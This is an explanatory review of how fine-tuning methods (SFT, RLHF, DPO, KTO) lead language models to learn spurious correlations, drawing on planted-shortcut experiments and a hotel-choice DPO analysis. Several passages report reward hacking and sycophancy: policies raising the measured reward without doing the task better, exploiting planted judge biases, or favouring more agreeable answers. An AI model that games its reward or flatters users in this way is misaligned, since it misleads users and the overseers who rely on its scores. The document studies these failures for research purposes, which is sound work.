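# Spurious correlations in the fine-tuning of language models and their effect on alignment with user intent

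## Fine-tuning methods and what makes a correlation spurious

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of material so that it answers questions and follows instructions. This material consists mainly of example answers for the model to copy and judgements about which of two answers is better.

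Both forms contain unintended regularities. The better answers in a dataset may also be longer, more polite, or more likely to agree with the person asking. A model can learn such a feature along with the quality of the answers, or instead of it. The correlation between the feature and quality is then spurious, though that term needs careful definition. A model that relies on this correlation can do well in training and still fail to give users what they wanted.

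### Learning from example answers

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses an example to show why. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering.

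Write x for the prompt, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the example answer, and π for the model in training, which gives a probability to every possible next token. (The field calls π the policy.) The loss, the number that training drives down, is

loss = −[log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that appears in the example. Pretraining uses the same loss, and the main differences are the data and the treatment of the prompt. In fine-tuning, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns only from the answer.

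The loss is calculated in the same way for every token of the answer. If all the example answers open with "Certainly" and the pretrained model gives that opening a probability of 1%, its term in the loss is about 4.6. A later token may carry the fact the user asked for, but if the model already gives it a probability of 90%, its term is only about 0.1. Early training therefore does more to teach the opening than to strengthen the fact. If only 70% of the examples open with "Certainly", the loss is lowest when the model opens that way 70% of the time. The loss does not distinguish the content of an answer from the habits of its writer. Developers also rely on this copying to teach the model to answer questions and to stop when the answer is complete.

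### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore also collect preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual statistical treatment, the Bradley-Terry model, supposes that each answer has a score r and that

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

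The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% for an answer that leads by 2 points. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference data. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the chosen answer and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one.

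In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer and π₀ is a reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

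The best policy under this objective is proportional to the reference policy weighted by the exponentiated reward, π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model gives one an undeserved 0.2 points, then with β at 0.1 that answer becomes e² times as likely as the other, or about seven times.

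Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss on the policy itself, with y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

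loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Each training step pushes the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, also removed the need for paired answers. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. It pushes the log ratio of π to π₀ above a reference point for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones. The method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it matched or beat DPO in their tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

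Training on comparisons teaches a model different incidental features than SFT does. SFT trains the model to copy whatever the examples contain. In a comparison, a feature that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a mannerism the two answers share, drops out of the difference r₁ − r₂, leaving only what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for a simple class of policies, where DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The regression cannot distinguish a mannerism that appears mostly in the chosen answers from quality.

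### What users want and what raters approve

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to OpenAI's GPT-3, aiming to make it act on user intent. They included in user intent both what the user asks for explicitly, such as the instruction itself, and what the prompt may leave unstated, such as wanting a truthful and harmless answer.

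A correct answer can still fail to match the user's intent, as when someone asks for a one-sentence explanation and receives nine accurate paragraphs. Some requests, such as one for a short poem, have no correct answer. A preference label also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is correct. As Lambert points out, that answer was only judged better than the alternatives, and all the answers may be wrong.

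Fine-tuning can also use human approval as its training signal. In the OpenAI project, most of the prompts came from the company's customers, but about 40 contractors judged the answers, so they had to work out what a stranger had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and researchers. In their best-known result, which also measures approval, raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data shared this preference at about the same rate, which suggests that it was not peculiar to the first group, but the same superficial features could have swayed both groups.

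Approval and intent overlap a good deal. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the fine-tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the overlap is incomplete even when users rate the answers themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how thumbs-up ratings can favour the more agreeable answer.

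### When a feature is spurious

A feature is causal if changing it alone would make the answer serve the user better or worse. A spurious feature correlates with the training label but is not causal.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states formally how a reward model r should treat a spurious feature Z. Let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. The reward model should satisfy r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′, a property known as counterfactual invariance. The direct way to check this is with counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. Such pairs are hard to make. For example, Wang and colleagues note that it is very hard to produce a length-50 counterpart to an answer of length 100. Cutting half the words usually cuts content as well.

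It is also unclear whose preferences count. Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious even if it influences annotators, because it should not determine how the model behaves in use. Yet they also assume that human preferences stay the same when spurious features change and causal ones do not. These claims are consistent only if the assumption is about people's considered preferences rather than the choices annotators record. On that reading, a label can be wrong, as the distinction between approval and intent requires.

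### Four pairs and a fifth

A toy dataset shows how training can fail to distinguish a causal feature from a spurious one. In each pair below, the rater chose the correct answer, which happens to be five words long, over a wrong answer of one word.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Australia's capital city is Canberra. | Sydney. |
| How many legs does a spider have? | A spider has eight legs. | Six. |
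| At what Celsius temperature does water boil at sea level? | Water boils at 100 degrees. | 90. |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | William Shakespeare wrote the play. | Marlowe. |

A reward that gives 2 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead in every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chosen answer an 88% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.127 per pair. A reward of half a point per word, regardless of correctness, gives the chosen answers 2.5 points and the rejected ones 0.5, so the lead and the loss are the same. Any weighted average of the two rewards also gives this loss. These pairs therefore cannot be used to tell the rewards apart, and neither could a thousand more of the same kind. Wang and colleagues accordingly class errors from spurious correlations as irreducible, meaning that neither more data nor a bigger model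 removes them.

A pair in which the correct answer is the shorter one would help distinguish the two rewards. For example, if a prompt asks which planet is closest to the Sun and the rater chooses "Mercury." over "The closest planet is Venus.", the correctness reward still assigns the rater's choice a probability of 88%. The length reward now assigns it 12%, and its loss on this pair rises to 2.127.

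In a set of five, that one pair is decisive. Among a thousand pairs of the old kind, it gives the correctness reward an advantage of only 0.002 in average loss, which is a weak training signal. Researchers had already found this problem in classifiers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule "yes, if the second sentence only reuses words from the first" and 261 contradicted it. Four classifiers did well on the standard test, but mostly scored below 10% on cases where this rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them, and call such rules shortcuts. Test data from the same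 source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

The problem appears under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Lambert reports an example from Chu and colleagues, in which models followed written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, and the test used left and right. SFT lowered per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. But a program can check each move in this task, so the result is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning would perform with a reward model that has learned a shortcut.

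RLHF training also produces a shift, because the policy keeps writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Under the length reward, a wrong answer of fifty words scores 25 points, while the correct answer, "Mercury.", scores half a point. Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In reward hacking, the score rises on new examples too, but the measure is flawed. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it penalizes any movement away from the reference model, including useful changes.

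### Accidents, rater biases and partial signals

Some spurious features are accidents of the dataset. If a developer builds pairs by matching answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, the strong model's verbal habits will correlate with the label, even though no rater cares about them. Answer length in the toy dataset is also an accident, since the rater chose on correctness alone. Such correlations tend to disappear in data from another source, and enough counterexamples can break them.

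Other spurious correlations come from the raters, who reward flattery or a confident tone but would reverse their choice if someone showed them what had influenced it. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer weigh too heavily in the comparison. More labels from the same people will have the same bias, so the developer has to change the instructions, the raters or how training uses their labels.

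Features that carry some real information about quality are the hardest to deal with. Length is the usual example, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs, although padding adds nothing. Length is still spurious by the strict definition, since the content makes the answer better and the word count only accompanies it. But the correlation can hold in new data, and a reward model that ignores length may predict quality less well than one that gives it some weight. The right weight depends on the user, because someone who wants a thorough briefing needs a longer answer than someone who wants a telephone number.

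A single feature can be all of these at once. Answers in a dataset may be long partly because of who wrote them, and may win partly because hurried raters take length as a sign of care. They may also contain more information. The label doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it records only which answer won.

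## Shortcuts planted in training data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO compared

Nobody knows exactly which spurious features ordinary training data contain, so it is hard to say how much of a model's behaviour comes from a shortcut. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the feature themselves. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI built nine datasets, each with a known flaw, and trained the same models on them using SFT, DPO and KTO.

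The models were Meta's Llama 3 "instruct" models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each dataset came in two versions, with the flaw in 10% or 90% of the examples. Three models, nine datasets, two versions and three training methods make 162 combinations. The researchers evaluated 162 trained models, so each combination was trained once.

### Two kinds of contamination

The datasets contain two kinds of planted flaws and cover three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving school arithmetic problems, and writing under constraints such as "Write exactly 2 sentences".

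In *feature ambiguity*, the correct answer contains a word or pattern that correctness does not require, and the rejected answer lacks it. In one dataset, this feature is a date. A training passage about the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez comes with the question of when he made his world championship debut. The chosen answer gives 13 April 2008, while the rejected one describes him as the youngest Spanish rider to take a pole position or podium. A model could learn from this pair either to answer the question or to include a date. The example isn't very clean, because a "when" question needs a date, and the date becomes spurious only when the question asks for something else.

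In *distributional narrowness*, the training data cover only a small part of the task. One arithmetic dataset restricts every correct answer to between 1 and 5. For example, the answer to a problem about baseball cards is 20, so the prompt adds an instruction to divide the result by 20. The chosen answer does the division and gets 1, while the rejected answer stops just before it. The model may learn to guess small numbers, though this pair also teaches it to finish the calculation.

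In SFT, a planted date is only a pattern for the model to copy. DPO and KTO also use the rejected answers, so the date predicts whether an answer was chosen or rejected.

### Results by task

The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in percent, first with 10% contamination and then with 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: keyword in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
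| Documents: date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer always in last 70% of passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: chosen answer always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Arithmetic: certain common words in correct answers | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
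| Writing: vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Writing: word limit and fixed sentence endings | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Writing: forbidden word and fixed sentence endings | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

On document questions with a planted keyword or date, SFT averaged 40% to 47%, compared with 30% to 32% for DPO and KTO. Raising the contamination to 90% barely changed these scores. But when 90% of the training examples had "no answer" as the correct response, SFT fell from 46.5% to 10.8% and came last. Such a model would presumably tell a user that a passage held no answer even when it did. The 70-billion-parameter model fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%, which counts against the researchers' tentative suggestion that larger models are more robust.

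DPO and KTO beat SFT in arithmetic by 11 to 26 points. More contamination did little harm here either, and in one case accuracy rose by about 10 points, for SFT on the dataset with answers from 1 to 5. SFT improved at all three model sizes, while KTO lost 5 points on the same data. It is not obvious why a narrower training set would help on ordinary problems.

Two of the three writing tasks are not useful for comparing the methods. They involve constraints such as ending every sentence with "upon", and one of the training answers begins "The sun rises high in the sky upon." Every SFT model scored zero on both tasks, at both levels. These unchanged scores are not evidence of robustness, because a score of zero cannot fall. DPO averaged 11.9% on one of the two tasks, but this came almost entirely from the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 34.0% while the larger two scored 1.3% and 0.3%.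 On the remaining task, where correct answers in the contaminated data used only the words "answer", "of" and "was", the methods scored within about 7 points of one another.

### Whole answers or differences between answers

Shuieh and colleagues suspect that SFT did well on document tasks because it trains the model to reproduce the whole answer, which helps the model attend to the passage. They suggest that preference methods may put too much weight on whatever pattern goes with correct answers. In arithmetic, they expect these methods' emphasis on differences between answers to help by separating right steps from wrong ones.

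*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) independently supports the idea that DPO concentrates on differences. It examines gradients, which determine how training adjusts each of a model's parameters. The two answers in a pair often share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the gradients from these shared tokens cancel in DPO but not in SFT.

What separates the answers can easily be style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which the chosen answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from a smaller one. Suppose that a feature appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and p₂ of the smaller model's. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, then picks the chosen one with probability

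½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If 80% of the larger model's answers use bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, the rule is right 75% of the time, however many pairs of answers the developer collects. In Curci and colleagues' tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, DPO on a dataset drawn from many models raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while DPO on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1. They did not train with SFT on these data, so their result supports only the part of the explanation about DPO.

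The Scale AI results fit the explanation badly. If a keyword or date had misled DPO and KTO on the document questions, they should have done worse when it appeared in 90% of the data than in 10%. Their scores barely changed, and the gap to SFT was already there at 10%. The "no answer" dataset fits even less well. Its chosen response was always the same phrase, which must have been very easy to tell from the rejected answers, yet DPO lost 2.5 points while SFT lost 36. The explanation also doesn't easily account for KTO, which doesn't compare the answers in a pair but scores close to DPO on most of the tasks.

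The amount of training is a simpler explanation. The SFT runs made three passes through the data with a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) of 0.00002. DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one pass at 0.000005. All of DPO's document averages lie between 28% and 31%, and all its arithmetic averages between 77% and 79%, regardless of the type of flaw or how common it was, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the models. SFT changed the models more, and whether they improved or got worse depended on the data. It may have taught them the answer style of the document dataset while damaging arithmetic skills they already had.

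This is only a conjecture, because Shuieh and colleagues report no scores for the models before training, and those scores would do much to settle the question. Two other studies offer some support, though neither tested DPO. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models' internal features before and after training and found that SFT replaced many of them, while reinforcement learning left most in place. *SFT or RL?* (2025) studied models that handle both images and text, and found that SFT before reinforcement learning did more damage to models that could already follow instructions than to base models. All the Llama models in the Scale AI experiment could already follow instructions.

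### How far the comparison can be trusted

The biggest weakness in the design is probably the lack of a clean control. It uses the 10% datasets in place of uncontaminated data, but a 10% flaw may already cause most of the harm. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" marked the correct option, then moved the note to a wrong option to test whether the models followed it. When 10% of the training examples carried the note, a version of Google's Gemma 2 model answered only 8.0% of these altered questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for a model trained without notes. With a nominal share of 1%, about 61 examples, accuracy was 47.8%. These figures come from single SFT runs, and a note in the prompt is a much more direct cue than a date in an answer, so they can't be applied directly to this comparison.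 Still, they make it unsafe to treat similar results from 10% to 90% contamination as evidence that a method resists the shortcut.

Each setting also had only one run, so the size of chance variation is unknown. For example, with KTO on the keyword dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 5 points as contamination rose, while the 70-billion-parameter model gained 2. Differences of that size in the table deserve little weight. The gaps of 15 to 25 points between SFT and the other methods recur across datasets and model sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

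Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged the document answers, while fixed rules checked the arithmetic and the writing. If GPT-4o mini scored answers higher for the short, direct style that SFT copies from the training examples, part of SFT's lead on documents would reflect that bias.

The study also measures only accuracy, not how often the models insert an unnecessary date or keyword. Some of the planted words in the arithmetic data are as common as "the" and "in", and a model could pick up the habit of using them without getting any more problems wrong. A model can also depend heavily on a shortcut and still pass an ordinary test. When Jia and Wu's models were trained with the note on every question, they still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy without it, but followed it on 97% to 100% of questions when it marked a wrong option.

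### Other experiments with known shortcuts

Jia and Wu also made the most direct comparison of SFT with DPO. They trained Qwen3-8B by both methods on the same 8,000 questions, each with a note on the correct option, and repeated each run three times. When the note was on a wrong option instead, the SFT models gave that option the highest score on 99.0% of questions, compared with 80.9% for DPO with β at 0.05 and 61.9% with β at 0.1.

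DPO therefore depended less on the cue, but still substantially. The lower figure at the larger β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, also fits the idea that how far a model moves in training matters. But SFT's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which leaves the same doubt as in the Scale AI experiment. The test also measured only the scores of the option letters, because the DPO models did not reach an answer within the short texts allowed.

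Two less similar experiments suggest that SFT fits the training task better and DPO copes better when the test differs from training. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) used both methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Shuieh and colleagues to ignore irrelevant features of the documents it reads. Both methods helped, but SFT did better on data like the training set and DPO did better on other data, which complicates any advice to choose SFT for document questions. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared the two methods using equal amounts of data in a required answer format. SFT learned the format faster, but DPO did better when the test called for a different one.

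When a shortcut solves nearly the whole training set, the choice of method may hardly matter. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied stories that test whether a model can track what each character believes. They found that simple rules could solve several popular datasets. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one of these datasets using SFT and two forms of reinforcement learning, one with written reasoning and one without. All three methods raised accuracy on the training task from 62% to between 94% and 96%. On a second dataset, all three scored 34% or 35%, below the untrained model's 43.6%. The second dataset also has a shortcut, so it is an imperfect test of reasoning, but the drop shows that what the models learned did not transfer. On a dataset without known shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored 89% and SFT scored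 83%. Zhong and colleagues blame the data for the failures, which seems right because all three methods gave such similar results.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, reached a similar view using narrow data with no planted flaw. They started from base models, which avoids one limit of the Scale AI design. After SFT on summaries of Reddit posts, a Llama model's summaries of news articles beat the human reference 36% of the time, according to a judge model. After SFT on news summaries written by a larger model, the figure was 83%. DPO and KTO on the same synthetic data reached 79% and 83%, so the data mattered far more than the method.

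Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning can reward a favoured behaviour only after the policy produces it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted biases in the judge that scored the answers. The policy exploited these biases in most settings but not in two, where the researchers guess that the behaviour was too rare for training to find it.

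The strength of the correlation also matters, and its effect may not grow gradually. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web or run code. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction mainly to questions that needed a search. When 80% of the questions with the instruction needed a search, the trained model searched on 13.5% of mathematics problems with the instruction, compared with 1.8% of the same problems without it. At 70%, the difference was gone. Each figure comes from one run, and there was no SFT comparison. If fine-tuning on fixed answers has a similar threshold, tests at 10% and 90% would not locate it.

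## A hotel-choice experiment and the mathematics of spurious preference learning

Experiments with planted shortcuts can show that a model picked up a feature, but they do not predict how heavily a model will rely on it or whether more data would help. Moya and colleagues derived an equation that predicts both for a simple class of policies trained with DPO, and they tested its main predictions on a small language model that chooses between hotels.

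### Choosing between hotels

Each prompt describes a traveller and two hotels, and the model must pick the better hotel. A hidden formula scores each hotel's utility from its price, distance from the destination, star rating and amenities, and the hotel with the higher score is the correct answer. The descriptions also mention the street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. The formula does not use these seven features, so they are spurious here, although a real traveller might well care how old a building is.

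In the training data, the spurious features correlate almost perfectly with the utility score, so the better hotel usually has the newer building and the bigger lobby. The researchers used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch on 5,000 such pairs. They then tested it on new pairs in which the correlation was the same as in training, absent, or reversed.

In other runs, they added enough tie pairs to make up 30% of the training data. The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal utility, and a coin toss decided the winner. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the best spurious features and the other had the worst. In low-contrast ties, the spurious features followed utility as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

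| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell 28 points when the correlation reversed, even though the utility formula had determined every training label. One figure in the first row looks slightly wrong, because with the correlation removed, the model scored 74.48% on one hotel position and 77.81% on the other, but the reported overall accuracy does not lie between them. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

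### From DPO to a linear equation

The derivation describes each answer y to a prompt x by a list of numbers φ(x, y), its features. Training can change only the weight that the policy puts on each feature. If θ is the list of changes in these weights, and π₀ is the reference model as before, the policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(θ·φ(x, y))

where θ·φ means each feature times its weight change, added up. Moya and colleagues call such a policy log-linear, because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for each prompt.

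Write Δ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer. The constant for the prompt cancels, so the DPO loss becomes that of a logistic regression on Δ:

loss = −log σ(β θ·Δ)

The quantity z = β θ·Δ is the chosen answer's lead. Averaged over all pairs, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is

−β · average of [1 − σ(z)] Δ

so pairs with a small or negative lead push hardest on the weights.

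This expression has no simple solution, but the S-shaped function σ is nearly straight around zero, where σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for leads between −1 and 1, and grows to about 0.12 at a lead of 2. Substituting the straight line gives

slope ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

Here μ is the average of Δ. The matrix Σ holds the average products of feature differences: the average square of each one on the diagonal, and the average product of two different ones elsewhere. Training settles where the slope is zero, which means

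Σθ = (2/β) μ

A larger β therefore makes the changes in the weights smaller but does not change their proportions. The same equation covers a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, with β set to 1 and a reference that scores everything at zero. RLHF therefore has the same weakness when developers train the reward model.

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, solving the equation for the spurious weight gives

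θ_s = (2/β) · [μ_s − (Σ_cs/Σ_cc) μ_c] / [Σ_ss − Σ_cs²/Σ_cc]

The denominator is positive unless the two features are perfectly correlated. The numerator contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The term μ_s is the *mean bias*, meaning that chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. The other term is the *correlation leakage*, which arises because pairs that differ in the causal feature also tend to differ in the spurious one.

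For a worked example, let both features have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.5, so that Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. Let the chosen answer lead by 0.4 on the causal feature and 0.3 on the spurious one, on average. In units of 2/β, the weights then have to satisfy

θ_c + 0.5 θ_s = 0.4 and 0.5 θ_c + θ_s = 0.3

In the solution, the causal feature has a weight of 0.333 and the spurious feature 0.133. The correlation between the features would account for a lead of 0.2 in the spurious feature. The actual lead is 0.3, and the policy puts weight on the spurious feature because of the extra 0.1.

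When there is no mean bias, leakage can teach the policy to avoid the spurious feature. If μ is (0.4, 0), for example, the weights are 0.533 and −0.267. When the features are positively correlated and chosen answers have more of both, mean bias raises the spurious feature's weight while leakage lowers it.

The paper's main theorem is that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero. "Generically" excludes special cases in which the numbers cancel exactly, which have probability zero if the numbers are picked at random from a continuous range.

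### More data of the same kind

The averages μ and Σ are taken over the full distribution of training pairs, so the equation gives the weights that unlimited data would produce. A dataset of n pairs gives an estimate of these weights, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√n. Collecting more pairs therefore brings the policy's spurious weight closer to the value given by the equation.

A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation holds. Under distribution shift, if the causal averages stay the same, the policy's average log-likelihood on the new pairs changes by about

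(β/2) θ_s · (μ_s in use − μ_s in training)

In the example, the chosen answer's average lead is 0.347 in training. It falls to 0.267 if the spurious feature's average drops to zero, and to 0.187 if that average changes sign. Even when it averages zero, the feature adds noise to each comparison, and a large lobby can overturn a close choice. This probably explains why the model trained with high-contrast ties did worse with the correlation removed (82.85%) than with it reversed (86.70%). In the reversed test, hotels of nearly equal utility also have lobbies of similar size, so a small remaining weight on lobby size rarely changes the outcome.

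Moya and colleagues found that more data also did not help a small neural network trained to compare items described by a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### When the two channels cancel

If the spurious average in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the correlation accounts for all of it, and the weights become 0.4 and exactly zero. A very ordinary assumption about raters produces this result, although it looks like one of the coincidences that the theorem excludes.

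Suppose that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to the causal feature. Let d be the difference in features between two answers before anyone has labelled them. The rater picks the first answer with probability σ(w d_c), where w measures how much the causal feature matters. Then Δ equals d with that probability and −d otherwise, so for a given pair its average is

d · [2σ(w d_c) − 1] ≈ d · w d_c / 2

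when margins are small. Averaging over all pairs gives μ_c = (w/2) Σ_cc and μ_s = (w/2) Σ_cs. The numerator in the formula for θ_s is then zero. With w at 0.8, these expressions reproduce the averages of 0.4 and 0.2.

The cancellation also holds without the straight-line approximation. The average loss of a logistic regression is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the features are not perfectly correlated, the only weights that achieve this are a causal weight of w/β and a spurious weight of zero. DPO then adds no spurious weight, but it does not remove any that the reference model already had.

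The gap in the theorem matters because DPO's derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Moya and colleagues assume that preferences do not respond to spurious features, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses the same log-linear set-up and assumption. If the labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model, the problem is one of the theorem's exceptions. However, Moya and colleagues point out that their theory uses only the averages μ and Σ and doesn't require Bradley-Terry raters.

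Given this calculation, the policy in the first example can also be interpreted as reproducing a bias of the raters. Under the small-margin approximation, Bradley-Terry raters who gave the causal feature a weight of 0.667 and the spurious one 0.267 would produce averages of 0.4 and 0.3. The learned weights, 0.333 and 0.133, are in the same proportion.

An appendix to the paper describes an experiment with labels of this kind. The features were correlated, and simulated raters chose between options according to a Bradley-Terry model that used only the causal features. During training, the spurious weights rose past the predicted value, then drifted down but ended above it. The researchers attribute the mismatch to score differences between options that had grown too large for the approximation to hold.

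If the spurious weight's final value were zero, one would expect it to rise and then fall, because the first training step moves the weights in proportion to μ, whatever happens later. In the example with averages of 0.4 and 0.2, small gradient steps raise the spurious weight to a peak of 0.077, where the causal weight is 0.246, before it falls back to zero. Unfinished training could explain why the weights in the experiment ended too high, though a sample of 10,000 pairs would also leave some error. Fine-tuning that stops early may therefore keep a spurious weight that longer training would have removed.

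### What breaks the cancellation

The most direct failure occurs when raters reward the spurious feature itself. If they give some weight to length or flattery, the policy learns that weight along with their other preferences and reproduces it more exactly with longer training.

The cancellation also fails if the model cannot represent the causal features well. Suppose labels depend on the quality of an answer, and the model has only two noisy measurements of that quality, a causal one with noise variance 1 and a spurious one with noise variance 0.25. The best predictor weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the spurious one gets four times the weight.

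Something similar probably happened in the neural-network test. The causal features there carried noise of size 1.0, while one spurious input was apparently six times the hidden quality with noise of only 0.15. The hotel model may have had a comparable problem. To compute utility, it must combine price, distance, stars and amenities according to the traveller's needs, whereas chain tier or lobby size alone predicts almost the same result.

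Perfectly correct labels can also break the cancellation. In the linear approximation, training pushes the better answer's lead in score towards 2 in every pair, regardless of how far apart the answers are in quality. Suppose the better answer always wins, and that it leads by 1 on the causal feature in half the pairs and by 3 in the other half. In 90% of pairs of each kind, it also leads by 1 on a spurious feature, and in the rest it trails by 1. The resulting weights are 0.295 for the causal feature and 0.328 for the spurious one, because the spurious feature helps to widen the lead in close pairs. Bradley-Terry raters often pick the worse answer in close pairs, and these mistakes remove the incentive to widen the lead. With the exact loss and unlimited training, the causal weight would eventually become much larger than the spurious one, since only a rule dominated by the causal feature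 ranks every pair correctly. A single pass through the data, as in the hotel experiment, probably stops well short of that.

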